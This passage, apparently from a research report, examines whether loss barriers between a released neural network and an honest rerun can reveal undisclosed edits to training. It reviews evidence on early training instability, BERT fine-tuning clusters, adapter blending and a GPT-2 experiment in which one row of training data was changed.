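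Sensitivity to small perturbations fades quickly during training. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5 percent of the way through training, around step 125 of 25,000. After the halfway point, only a perturbation of 10 percent of the initial scale still produced a barrier. The direction also began to matter, and random directions produced smaller barriers than the gradient of a batch.

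This suggests that when training becomes stable depends on how large the disturbance is. In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-20 took until 3 percent of training to withstand different data orders, but a difference the size of a rounding error may be harmless much sooner. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained ResNet-20 with different settings. A checker who can reproduce the data order exactly could probably start from an earlier checkpoint than one who can't.

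Unlike a single nudge, rounding also continues at every step. Kwok and colleagues compared single nudges with the kind of continuing noise that Frankle and colleagues used, and the continuing noise always produced barriers at least as high. So the barriers from single nudges are better read as a minimum for what an ordinary rerun would show.

### Whether reordering units removes the barrier

If the early nudge only led the two copies to store similar functions with their units in a different order, permutation alignment could remove the barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues tried this with the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin*, but it did not lower the barriers.

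A failed match could mean that the method missed the right order of units. Kwok and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same kind of matching somewhat lowers the barrier between networks with different starting weights, which should be the harder case. They also compared the networks' internal responses to the same images, using a measure that ignores the order of units. Pairs with higher barriers responded more differently, so the copies had apparently learned different functions, not the same function with its units reordered.

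An honest rerun from random weights can have a high loss barrier between it and the released model, and can also behave differently on individual inputs, even when no hidden symmetry explains either difference. Both differences are therefore ambiguous evidence for the checker.

### Why tiny differences grow

A short calculation shows how a difference in the tenth decimal place can matter. Suppose two copies differ by a small amount δ in one direction, and the loss surface has curvature h in that direction, so that the gradient changes by h for every unit of distance. Their gradients then differ by hδ. With learning rate η, one training step turns the difference into

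δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ

and after n steps it is (1 − ηh)ⁿδ. The table starts with a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about the size of the one-bit change.

| Learning rate | Curvature | Factor per step | Size of difference after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 (gentle bowl) | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 25 (steep bowl) | −1.5 | About 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −5 (ridge) | 1.5 | About 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 25 (steep bowl) | 0.75 | Practically zero |
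| 0.01 | −5 (ridge) | 1.05 | About 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

Where the loss curves upward, both copies move towards the minimum and the difference between them disappears, as long as ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, is below 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the difference grows. Where the loss curves downward, the copies move apart at any learning rate.

The calculation also suggests why training is easily destabilized at the start. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the loss surface of language models is steep early in training and then flattens. Developers usually begin with a very low learning rate and raise it over the first few hundred or thousand steps, a practice called warm-up. Warm-up keeps ηh small while h is large, and the same study found that training often becomes unstable when warm-up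 is too short.

However, the formula at best describes how the copies begin to separate, because it assumes constant curvature, which is reasonable only while they are very close together. It predicts that the difference between them grows exponentially, and that a nudge a thousand times smaller leads to a difference a thousand times smaller. Kwok and colleagues tracked the weight distance and the barrier during training and found that neither grew exponentially, and that the size of the nudge made almost no difference to how either grew.

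### Settings that make training more stable

Kwok and colleagues also varied the training recipe to see what would make an untrained network less fragile. Extending the warm-up from their standard 2 percent of training to 20 percent lowered the barriers. Replacing the 20-layer network with a wider eight-layer one helped more than any other single change. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but nudges at the very start of training still produced barriers.

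Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, made training less stable. This is discouraging for a checker because most large language models are trained with some version of Adam, although the experiment used a small image network.

The evidence on batch size is conflicting. Kwok and colleagues write in their main text that quadrupling the batch size improved stability, but in an appendix they describe higher barriers with larger batches. They also give conflicting accounts of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Earlier work that Hepburn and colleagues summarize found that large batches and low learning rates counteract training noise. One reason to trust the earlier finding for ordinary reruns is that a larger batch averages over more examples, so changing the data order changes each gradient less.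 Kwok and colleagues used nudges of the same size for every batch size, which removes that benefit from their experiment.

Extra width helps the checker only up to a point. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide, independently trained networks become linearly connected without any reordering of their units, provided the blended model's outputs are rescaled to correct its confidence. If this were true of a released model, honest reruns would no longer cause false alarms, but almost any other model with the same layout and task would also pass.

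### Language models

A checker would most like to know the barrier between two large language models that start from the same weights, see the same data in the same order and differ only by rounding, but this measurement appears to be missing from the literature. Published results include weight distances for runs that diverge at the start, and results from blending the weights of runs that diverge late.

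The distances between the runs' weights are large. The cosine of the angle between two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), pretraining runs of a one-billion-weight model differed from the first step even though they used the same seed, code and settings. The final weights of a rerun had a cosine of 0.110 with those of the original, compared with 0.0004 for runs with different seeds. If the two weight vectors have the same length, a cosine of 0.110 means they are about 94 percent as far apart as unrelated ones.

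A similar case comes from mislabelled variants of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The names of some published variants indicate different starting weights from the original. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) checked the models' checkpoints and found that these variants have the same starting weights and data order as the original. They are, in effect, accidental reruns, yet they ended about as far from the original as models that had seen the data in another order.

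The distance between two models is an unreliable guide to the barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that image networks that were farther apart had higher barriers, but the relationship was weak or absent in the language models they fine-tuned. Speck and Shepard trained pairs of GPT-2 models that split at step 200, about 2 percent of the way through training, and the barrier between them was 3.0 percent of the barrier between models with different seeds. After the split, the paired models saw the same data except for one row of text, so the result is better evidence about small differences than about a change in data order.

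Developers have much more experience with runs that split late in training, because averaging such runs can produce a better model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the average of independent pretraining runs scored close to random on standard tests. When the runs instead continued training from a pretrained model, their average did slightly better than an ensemble, which runs the models separately and combines their answers.

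The same approach works at larger scales. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an openly published model with seven billion weights. Its developers started from one pretrained checkpoint and ran the next stage, mid-training, three times on 50 billion tokens in different orders. They did this with six data mixtures, and each time the average of the three resulting models did at least as well as the best single run. For the 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran mid-training twice with different data orders and averaged the results. Those two runs shared 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and differed only in the 100 billion tokens of mid-training, so they had about 98 percent of the two stages in common.

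If averaging models' weights produces a model that performs as well as the originals, that is good evidence that there is no barrier at the equal blend, although test scores are coarser than loss and a single blend doesn't cover the whole line. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring loss along the line in *Trajectory Soup*. They trained several branches from one pretrained checkpoint, averaged the best checkpoints within each branch to reduce noise, and then mixed pairs of these averages in different proportions. The best mixture had a lower validation loss than either of the two averages in it, even though the branches had moved in quite different directions.

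Huang and colleagues' branches differed in noise, and some also used a different learning rate, batch size, schedule or even optimizer. The study excluded branches whose training loss was more than 1 percent above the baseline, and the rest blended well. This is reassuring about the first premise but worrying about the second, because a publisher who changed the learning rate during mid-training without disclosing it would have made an edit, yet a rerun from the same checkpoint would probably still be connected to the release.

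In language models with up to 32 billion weights, runs that branch late from a shared checkpoint therefore seem to end in the same basin. Branching between the first step and the last few percent of training is mostly untested at that size. Results from image networks vary too much to extrapolate with confidence, since the stable point ranges from the very start of training to 20 percent of the way through.

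### Where the rerun should begin

A checker who starts from the publisher's random initial weights should expect trouble reaching the same basin, even with complete information about the original run. Rounding differences appear at the first step, when changing a single weight can send a network into another basin. Most of the evidence for this comes from image networks, and the distances between language models are consistent with it.

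A high barrier from such a rerun would be almost no evidence of editing. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, ten are edited. If 90 percent of the honest releases and all of the edited ones show a high barrier, the test flags 901 models, ten of them edited. The chance that a flagged model is edited is then 1.1 percent, compared with 1.0 percent before the test. The 90 percent is only illustrative, but the true share of honest releases with a high barrier would have to be very low for an accusation to be fair.

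A rerun from an early published checkpoint is much more promising. If the checkpoint comes after the network has become stable, an honest rerun should normally end in the same basin as the release, even if the data order differs. The checkpoint should include the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients, and restarting without them adds a disturbance that the original run didn't have.

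Starting the rerun from a checkpoint leaves all earlier training unchecked. If the publisher slipped poisoned data into the first 1 percent of training and the rerun starts at 3 percent, both models inherit the effect, and no comparison between them can reveal it. Starting later makes false alarms rarer but leaves more of the training unexamined.

Exact replay could cover the gap, at the fivefold cost of *OPEN-1B*. Few publishers would pay that for a whole run, but using it for only the first 2 percent of training would raise the total cost by about 8 percent. A checker could then verify that opening stretch bit for bit and use the barrier test for the rest. If a model needed 20 percent of its training to become stable, as ResNet-50 did, the extra cost would be about 80 percent, so the appeal of this approach depends on how early large language models become stable.

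## Honest fine-tuning runs that end in different basins

Most released models have been fine-tuned from weights that already work. A checker who repeats only the fine-tuning avoids the unstable first steps of training from random weights, so the first premise, that honest runs share a basin, should be most likely to hold here. It mostly holds for image models, but for some language models, honest runs with different seeds have ended in separate basins.

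### The expectation from image models

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet classifier on chest X-rays, other photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Copies from separate runs generally had no barrier between them, and some blends were slightly more accurate than either copy. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

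The fine-tuned copies also made more similar mistakes than networks trained from random weights, and their weights ended closer together. On the photographs, the distance between two networks' weights was 193 for the fine-tuned copies and 815 for those trained from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that pretraining leads later runs into one basin, but they studied only images and warned that fine-tuning on text differs in important ways.

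Newer results on images agree with theirs. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on small sets of examples. On each of three datasets, all three pairs of seeds had a barrier of zero. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes fine-tuning in general as a small change that typically stays in the pretrained model's basin.

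### A hundred copies of BERT

The first signs that honest fine-tuning runs might end in different basins came from the models' behaviour, before anyone had measured barriers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT has no built-in way to choose among these labels, so developers add a classifier head, a small final layer with random starting weights. The 100 runs differed only in those starting weights and in the order of the training examples.

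All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary MNLI examples, and two models typically gave the same answer to 93 percent of them. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It fails when the subject and object swap places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with this kind of swap, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would score 50.

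Juneja and colleagues tested whether differences in behaviour among the same 100 models matched barriers in the loss. They picked the five best and five worst models on the HANS examples with overlapping words. The best models were well connected to each other, and so were the worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose along the line between a model from one group and a model from the other.

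### Sorting the models into clusters

To see whether the other models split the same way, Juneja and colleagues compared every pair:

1. They drew a random sample of 512 ordinary validation examples.
2. For each pair of models, they measured the loss on this sample at intervals of a tenth along the straight line between them.
3. From each curve they computed the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line.
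4. They used the gaps as distances in spectral clustering, a method that links nearby items strongly and then divides the network of links where it is weakest.

The clusters matched behaviour on HANS even though the procedure used no diagnostic examples. Twelve of the 100 MNLI models fell into a smaller cluster, and all twelve scored poorly on the overlapping-word examples. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split among 100 BERT models they had fine-tuned on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The diagnostic set for that task, PAWS-QQP, contains questions whose words have been reordered, which can change their meaning.

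| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, overlapping words (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed duplicates and false ones.)

The evidence for different strategies is much stronger on MNLI than on QQP. On QQP, the clusters' averages differ by only about 0.01 on either test, and the ordinary examples separate the clusters better than PAWS-QQP does, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that reordered words may not be what divides the QQP models. They also measured the gaps and the ordinary scores on the same validation set, which may exaggerate how well the ordinary scores separate the clusters.

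On MNLI, models in the smaller cluster tended to do better than those in the larger one on a different trap in HANS, in which the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first. For example, "if the singer left, the band stopped" doesn't imply that the singer left. A model needs some grasp of grammar to fall for this, because it has to recognize "the singer left" as a unit. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as using grammar, sometimes wrongly, and the smaller one as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

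Cluster membership predicted the HANS scores well. Sharpness, meaning how much small changes to the weights raise the loss, predicted them poorly, so it probably doesn't explain why some models were weaker. The ordinary loss barrier had a correlation of −0.49 with the HANS scores, and the convexity gap had a stronger one. A checker would probably start with the ordinary barrier, and so could miss some of these differences in strategy.

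### Why runs become fixed in a cluster

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training. Some models near the boundary between the clusters drifted into the larger one. Those nearer the middle of either cluster moved further towards its centre, so more training made them less likely to switch.

A model with one weight, x, and a loss of (x² − 1)² behaves the same way. The loss is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hump of height 1 at x = 0. Under gradient descent, a run that starts at x = 0.1 ends at 1, and a run that starts at x = −0.1 ends at −1. Suppose a noisy batch lowers x by 0.3 during the first run. If x is still 0.1, it becomes −0.2, which is past the hump, and the run ends at −1. If x has already reached 0.9, it falls to 0.6 and the run still ends at 1.

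A real network has far more directions in which to escape, but the same two effects probably apply. Training moves a run away from the boundary, and the random part of each update shrinks because BERT's standard recipe lowers the learning rate towards zero. A difference in data order can therefore determine which basin a run ends in if it comes early, but it has little effect near the end.

### Results from other models

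The split between clusters doesn't appear in every language model. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, which writes its answers as text, on MNLI and a reading comprehension task. Pairs that differed only in data order were well connected. So were pairs trained on separate halves of MNLI, which suggests that models don't have to see the same examples to share a basin.

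But Qin and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, so they could easily have missed a small cluster. If T5 runs split 88 to 12 as BERT's did, about 21 percent of random pairs would have one run in each cluster, and a sample of three independent pairs would contain no such pair about half the time. Their result shows that connected runs are common in T5, but it can't rule out a minority basin.

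Juneja and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining and a slightly different recipe. The RoBERTa models did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, so they suggested that longer pretraining might remove the split. However, the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models. A checker would still find these barriers, but could no longer explain them by dividing the models into two groups.

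### More pretraining can reduce stability

Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly, using checkpoints from two pretraining runs of MultiBERT, a public reproduction of BERT. They took the weights after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps and fine-tuned two identical copies of each on five language tasks, giving one copy a single small perturbation, as in their experiments with untrained networks.

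Larger nudges and earlier nudges produced higher barriers. More pretraining didn't reliably reduce them. The most heavily pretrained weights had the highest barriers on two tasks: QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. On QNLI, the last checkpoint of the first run was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91 percent, compared with 89 and 84 percent for that run's two earlier checkpoints.

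Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights that writes text one token at a time, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They started from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and the later checkpoints again tended to produce higher barriers. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the exact sizes of the barriers are uncertain, but the pattern appears in two quite different kinds of language model.

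Kwok and colleagues suggest that a heavily pretrained model may overfit its pretraining text and become brittle. MultiBERT saw its pretraining text about 100 times. They note that before fine-tuning, the first run's last checkpoint scored 44 percent on QNLI, while the earlier ones scored 52 and 54. This is weak evidence because QNLI has two possible answers and the classifier head was untrained, so all three scores are close to chance.

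Image models also give mixed results. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning ResNet-50 much more stable. But among four vision transformers, the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as an otherwise similar model without it. So a checker can't assume that honest reruns from a thoroughly trained starting model will end in the same basin.

### Weight distance is not a substitute

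Measuring the distance between two sets of weights takes much less compute than measuring the barrier between them, because it doesn't require evaluating any blends of the two. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier were linked in ResNets, whether the networks were fine-tuned or trained from random weights. In their fine-tuned BERT models, the link was weak at best, and almost absent on QNLI and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

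They present this as a contrast between vision and language, but their other results don't fit that division. The correlation was weak or absent in a vision transformer, while the language model OLMo showed a clearer one, more like the ResNets'. The type of network and the task may matter more than whether the data are images or text.

Even in the ResNets, two copies could end far apart with no barrier between them. When Kwok and colleagues slightly perturbed a fully pretrained ResNet-50 early in fine-tuning, the two copies ended about 39 units apart. With a perturbation a thousand times larger, they ended about 40 units apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases.

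*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, with two algorithms. One makes random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, while the other uses gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. After the first task, the random-change method had moved the model 87 units from its starting point and the gradient method had moved it 1 unit. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the resulting models were also about 87 units apart. Yet blends of the two models showed no significant drop in accuracy. Hoy and colleagues tested only three blends and measured accuracy, not loss, so they could have missed a narrow or modest rise in loss.

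Among the MNLI models, however, Juneja and colleagues found that distance separated the two clusters very well. This is compatible with the weak correlation in other BERT models, because distance can indicate which of two groups a model belongs to without predicting the barrier height for each pair. A checker would have to find out how distance behaves for the particular model and task before relying on it.

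### Barriers between adapters

Many developers fine-tune large models by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones alone. In the most common method, LoRA, the change to a weight matrix W₀ is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B this way several times. They found loss barriers on the straight lines between the results, though curved paths of low loss connected them. This looks like recent evidence against the first premise in a model with 7 billion weights, but there is a complication. They blended A and B separately, which is different from blending the full weights. Halfway between two adapters, the change to the model is

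½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

whereas the average of the two full models has a change of ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The terms that mix one run's B with the other's A have no counterpart in either model. In the worst case, the second adapter is the first with every sign reversed. The two products are then identical, so the models are too, but the blended adapter is zero and all the fine-tuning disappears.

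Because A starts from random values, separate runs can easily store similar changes in different forms. This may explain some of the barriers that Dold and colleagues found. Qin and colleagues saw a related effect with a different kind of adapter. Performance dropped sharply along the line between runs with different random starting values, but only slightly when the runs differed in data order. A checker should multiply B by A, add the product to the original weights, and then blend the full models.

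### A real difference that nobody planted

The barriers between BERT models are not an artefact of this kind, because Juneja and colleagues blended full models. Shuffled units probably don't explain the barriers either. Kwok and colleagues also found that BERT pairs with higher barriers differed more in their internal responses to the same inputs. The barrier can therefore reveal a difference in how two models work that ordinary test scores barely show.

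The barrier is useful for testing whether two models behave alike. A buyer might well want to know that one model gets 10 percent of the overlapping-word examples right and the other gets 30. But the checker wants to know whether the publisher changed something, and here nobody did. Both models came from the same pretrained weights, data and code, and they learned different strategies by chance. A tampering test that treats the barrier as evidence of a change would therefore give a false alarm, even though the models do differ.

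The sizes of the two MNLI clusters, 12 and 88 models, allow a rough estimate of how often this could happen. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of a release and a rerun, 1,056, or 21 percent, take one model from each cluster. If all of these pairs have a high barrier and no others do, about a fifth of honest releases would fail the test. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases with ten edited, the test would flag about 211 honest models. Even if it also flagged all ten edited models, they would make up less than 5 percent of those flagged.

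Repeating the rerun is of limited help. If an honest release is in the smaller cluster, there is still about a 53 percent chance that five independent reruns all land in the larger one. The release would then look like the odd one out in every comparison.

### Sharing the head and the data order

A publisher can make such false alarms rarer by releasing the classifier head's starting weights and a record of the data order along with the pretrained weights. The head is tiny, with only 2,048 of the 340 million weights in the version of BERT studied in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020). To separate the effect of the head's starting weights from that of data order, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 sets of starting head weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs on each of three tasks. They did another 225 runs on a fourth task.

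The head's initialization and the data order mattered about equally. On a paraphrase task, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 when both varied, and fixing one or the other lowered it only to about 0.058 or 0.059. These figures describe accuracy, not barriers, and the spread is wider because some runs failed to learn the task at all. Still, a checker who matches only the head or only the data order shouldn't expect a close match.

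Starting from a shared head may help more with barriers than with scores. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 BERT models on CoLA from the same starting head, changing only the data order. Only one model had substantial barriers between it and the others, so about 4 percent of pairs would cause a false alarm. They caution that finding only one may be due to chance, and CoLA is a different task from MNLI. A checker who treated barriers as a sign of tampering would have rejected this outlier, which was the best of the 48 at judging sentences from unfamiliar sources.

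Changing the training recipe can also reduce the head's influence. Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With the rest of the network frozen, the head's loss surface is a single bowl, so different runs reach nearly the same head before the other weights start to move. The gaps between MNLI models became much smaller, although a slight outlier remained. A checker can't adopt this method alone, because the rerun has to follow the publisher's recipe.

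If the checker has the head, the data order and any other random choices made during training, only rounding can still make the runs differ. The BERT results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that smaller disturbances cause lower barriers, although they disturbed training only once, while rounding acts at every step. But *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a replication of Summers and Dinneen's finding that tiny differences are enough to make runs vary. Sharing the head and the data order should therefore make false alarms less common, but can't rule them out.

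The head is usually not an issue for chatbots, because fine-tuning reuses the pretrained model's output layer. In reinforcement learning, though, the model generates answers at random and learns from their scores, so two runs with the same questions soon train on different text. To give a checker the same training data, the publisher would have to save those answers too.

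## One row of training data changed in a language model

Most of the model pairs so far differed by chance or by a small change to the weights. Speck and Shepard changed one known piece of the training data and kept everything else the same, which is closer to what a dishonest publisher might do. They wanted to know how much a single example contributes to a finished language model. Researchers normally estimate this with formulas, because measuring it requires training the model again without the example. Training one of their small GPT-2 models took 9.8 hours, so they had time for 32 runs.

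### Three texts and an untouched twin

Speck and Shepard trained four models from each of eight seeds. The four models had the same weights up to step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them received a new text in one of the batch's 256 rows, and the fourth, the twin, kept the original row. All four then went back to the same data in the same order. The inserted texts were each 194 tokens long:

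- a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on part of the Beatles' 1964 tour
- a similar passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles
- random keyboard characters

Each text was in an otherwise identical 1,024-token row, which replaced the whole original row. An altered model and its twin therefore trained on unrelated rows at step 200, while two altered models trained on rows that differed only in the 194 tokens.

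Speck and Shepard checked the shared starting point by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights at step 199. They made the change at step 200 because the learning rate peaks there.

They also wrote the two Beatles passages so that each would change the batch's gradient by almost the same amount, about 2.2 percent of the gradient's length. Otherwise, the results might have differed only because one passage had changed the weights more. The random characters changed the gradient by about 10 percent more than the passages did, and in a different direction.

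The main comparison, which they fixed before training, was between the barriers that the two passages produced. They first described it as a test of true against false text. After seeing the result, they recast it as a test of whether the training data mentions the passage's subject. Nicol's full name appears in that data four times and Harrington's never does. With a single pair of passages, the experiment can't separate the effect of a passage's truth from the effect of its subject appearing in the training data.

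### Small barriers, large distances

| Pair | Mean barrier (nats) | Range of barriers | Mean weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist and twin | 0.1530 | 0.139–0.183 | 236.9 |
| Real drummer and twin | 0.1462 | 0.116–0.189 | 233.4 |
| Random characters and twin | 0.1445 | 0.115–0.183 | 234.8 |
| Twins with different seeds | 4.9303 | 4.661–6.054 | 532.9 |

Each of the 24 altered models was trained with one row replaced out of about 2.4 million. Their average weight distance from the twin was 235, or 44.1 percent of the distance between models trained from different random seeds. The average barrier to the twin, however, was only 0.148 nats, or 3.0 percent of the average barrier between seeds.

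A rise of 0.148 nats means the worst blend gives the correct next token about 14 percent less probability, on average, than it would if its loss lay on the chord. A rise of 4.93 nats divides that probability by almost 140, which makes the blend useless as a language model.

The barrier measurements are precise. Speck and Shepard remeasured the barrier for eight of the pairs on four times as much text, and none changed by more than 1.3 percent.

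They conclude that the new row moved the model but left it in the same basin. If so, the experiment is a counterexample to the second premise, though a defender of that premise could reply that the edit was too small to matter.

### The passage fades while the weights drift

The models did learn the new passages. Speck and Shepard tested each passage on two models with the same seed, one that had seen it and one that had seen the other passage. Fifty steps after the change, the model that had seen the passage had the lower loss on it for all eight seeds. The difference was 0.039 nats for the invented pianist and 0.044 for the real drummer. By the end of training, its loss was on average 0.0095 nats lower for the pianist and 0.0093 nats higher for the drummer, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

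The evidence that the model forgot is stronger for the invented pianist than for the real drummer. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it has a good chance (usually 80 percent) of finding. For the pianist, this was 0.025 nats at the end of training, so an advantage that stayed at 0.039 would probably have shown up. For the drummer, it was 0.079, well above the original advantage of 0.044, so some of that learning could have survived unnoticed.

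Meanwhile, the weights kept moving apart. The table shows results for the models that saw the passage about the pianist, averaged over the eight seeds. The loss differences come from the nearest step that Speck and Shepard list.

| Step | Weight distance from twin | Difference in training loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.38 | 0.0063 |
| 299 | 8.72 | 0.0101 |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | 0.0018 |
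| 9,535 | 236.9 | 0.0014 |

The difference in training loss started at about 0.0008 nats at step 200 and fell below 0.0001 within ten steps, as if the disturbance were dying out. It then grew more than a hundredfold over roughly the next 70 steps before slowly declining. The distance between the models reached 92 percent of its final value by about the midpoint of training, so they moved only slightly farther apart in the second half.

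### Why the two ratios are so far apart

Part of the gap between 44.1 and 3.0 percent is simple geometry. Suppose the loss along the line between two models is a hump shaped like an upside-down parabola. If the hump's curvature has size κ and the models are a distance d apart, then

barrier = κd²/8

If the curvature were equal, a pair at 44.1 percent of the distance would have 0.441², or about 19 percent, of the barrier. The measured 3.0 percent is less than a sixth of that. In this simplified picture, the loss therefore also curves much less along the line between an altered model and its twin than along the line between two seeds.

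The models' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, suggest why. Speck and Shepard compared them by running the same text through pairs of models. The typical cosine between an altered model and its twin was 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the layer, but it was practically zero between models with different seeds. Yet these models scored 0.88 to 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotations, where 1 means identical. They seem to process text similarly but store the results in different coordinates. Averaging weights that use different coordinates scrambles them, but an altered model and its twin still use nearly the same coordinates.

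Conversely, a small distance between two networks' weights does not rule out a barrier. Some of the deeper image classifiers that Hepburn and colleagues trained had similar weights but a clear barrier between them.

Speck and Shepard qualify each ratio. The distance between seeds includes the mismatch in coordinates, which doesn't affect what the models compute. Aligning the models first would shrink that distance and raise the ratio, so they call 44.1 percent a lower bound.

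They qualify the 3.0 percent by noting that the barrier between seeds may have little room to grow. The worst blends have a loss near 8.1 nats, compared with about 3.2 for the original models, and guessing equally among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Weight distance has no comparable reference point. Loss can exceed 10.8 nats, because a model that is confidently wrong does worse than guessing. In Li and Shen's measurements, one unaligned blend of two tiny Pythia models reached a perplexity of almost 3 million, or a loss of about 14.9 nats.

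Speck and Shepard also call the roughly fifteenfold gap between the two ratios a lower bound, because alignment would raise the 44.1 percent. This is less convincing, since alignment would raise the 3.0 percent too. Mismatched coordinates inflate the barrier between seeds as well as the distance. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two six-layer GPT-2-type models separately and found a barrier of 4.35 nats, close to Speck and Shepard's 4.93. Matching the weights without using the loss lowered the barrier to 1.57, and then adjusting the match to reduce the loss of the blends lowered it to 0.41.

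If alignment lowered Speck and Shepard's barrier between seeds by the same proportions, the barrier would fall to about 1.8 or 0.46 nats, and 0.148 nats would be 8 or 32 percent of it. Even at 8 percent, the gap could stay fifteenfold only if aligned models from different seeds were closer together than an altered model and its twin. That seems unlikely, especially since Kwok and colleagues note that reordering units generally doesn't reduce weight distance by much. The gap is probably real, but smaller than fifteenfold after adjusting both ratios for alignment.

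### The barrier did not reveal what the row contained

The average barriers for the passages about the invented pianist and the real drummer differed by 0.0068 nats (p = 0.51), and only three of the eight seeds gave a difference with the same sign as the average. The random characters changed the gradient most but had the lowest average barrier, by a margin too small to mean anything. The weight distances for the three texts were within 2 percent of each other at every checkpoint that Speck and Shepard compared, and the differences in training loss followed the same curve.

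The barrier therefore showed that two runs had diverged, but not why. A false biography and a string of random keystrokes had the same effect on it. The text used to measure the barrier mentions neither musician, so the barrier couldn't directly show what a model had learned about them. Someone checking a model without knowing what to look for has the same problem.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of content. The difference between the two passages' barriers had a standard deviation of 0.028 nats across seeds, so an average over eight seeds has a standard error of about 0.01. The minimum detectable effect was 0.032 nats, roughly a fifth of the average barrier. Halving that minimum would take about four times as many seeds.

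Comparing models with the same seed usually removes some of this variation, but it hardly helped here because a seed that had a high barrier with one passage was no more likely to have a high barrier with the other. Speck and Shepard would therefore use any extra computing time to test more pairs of passages, which would take as long as running more seeds and would show whether the result holds for other texts.

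Hepburn and colleagues suggest that a difference in data acts like additional gradient noise, which would explain why the meaning of a text is irrelevant. Speck and Shepard say that their result fits this view. If so, a stronger disturbance should matter more, but this experiment barely tests that, because the random characters changed the gradient by only 10 percent more than the passages did. If the barrier grew in proportion, it would rise by about 0.015 nats, less than half of what the main comparison could reliably detect.

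### Choosing a cut-off without honest reruns

All 24 barriers between altered models and their twins lie between 0.115 and 0.189 nats. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag every altered model, and a cut-off of 0.2 would flag none. To choose between them, a checker has to know how large the barrier is when nothing has been changed, which these experiments don't measure. On Speck and Shepard's machines, an honest rerun would give exactly the same weights and a barrier of zero. The checker could then detect an edit by comparing the two weight files, without blending the models.

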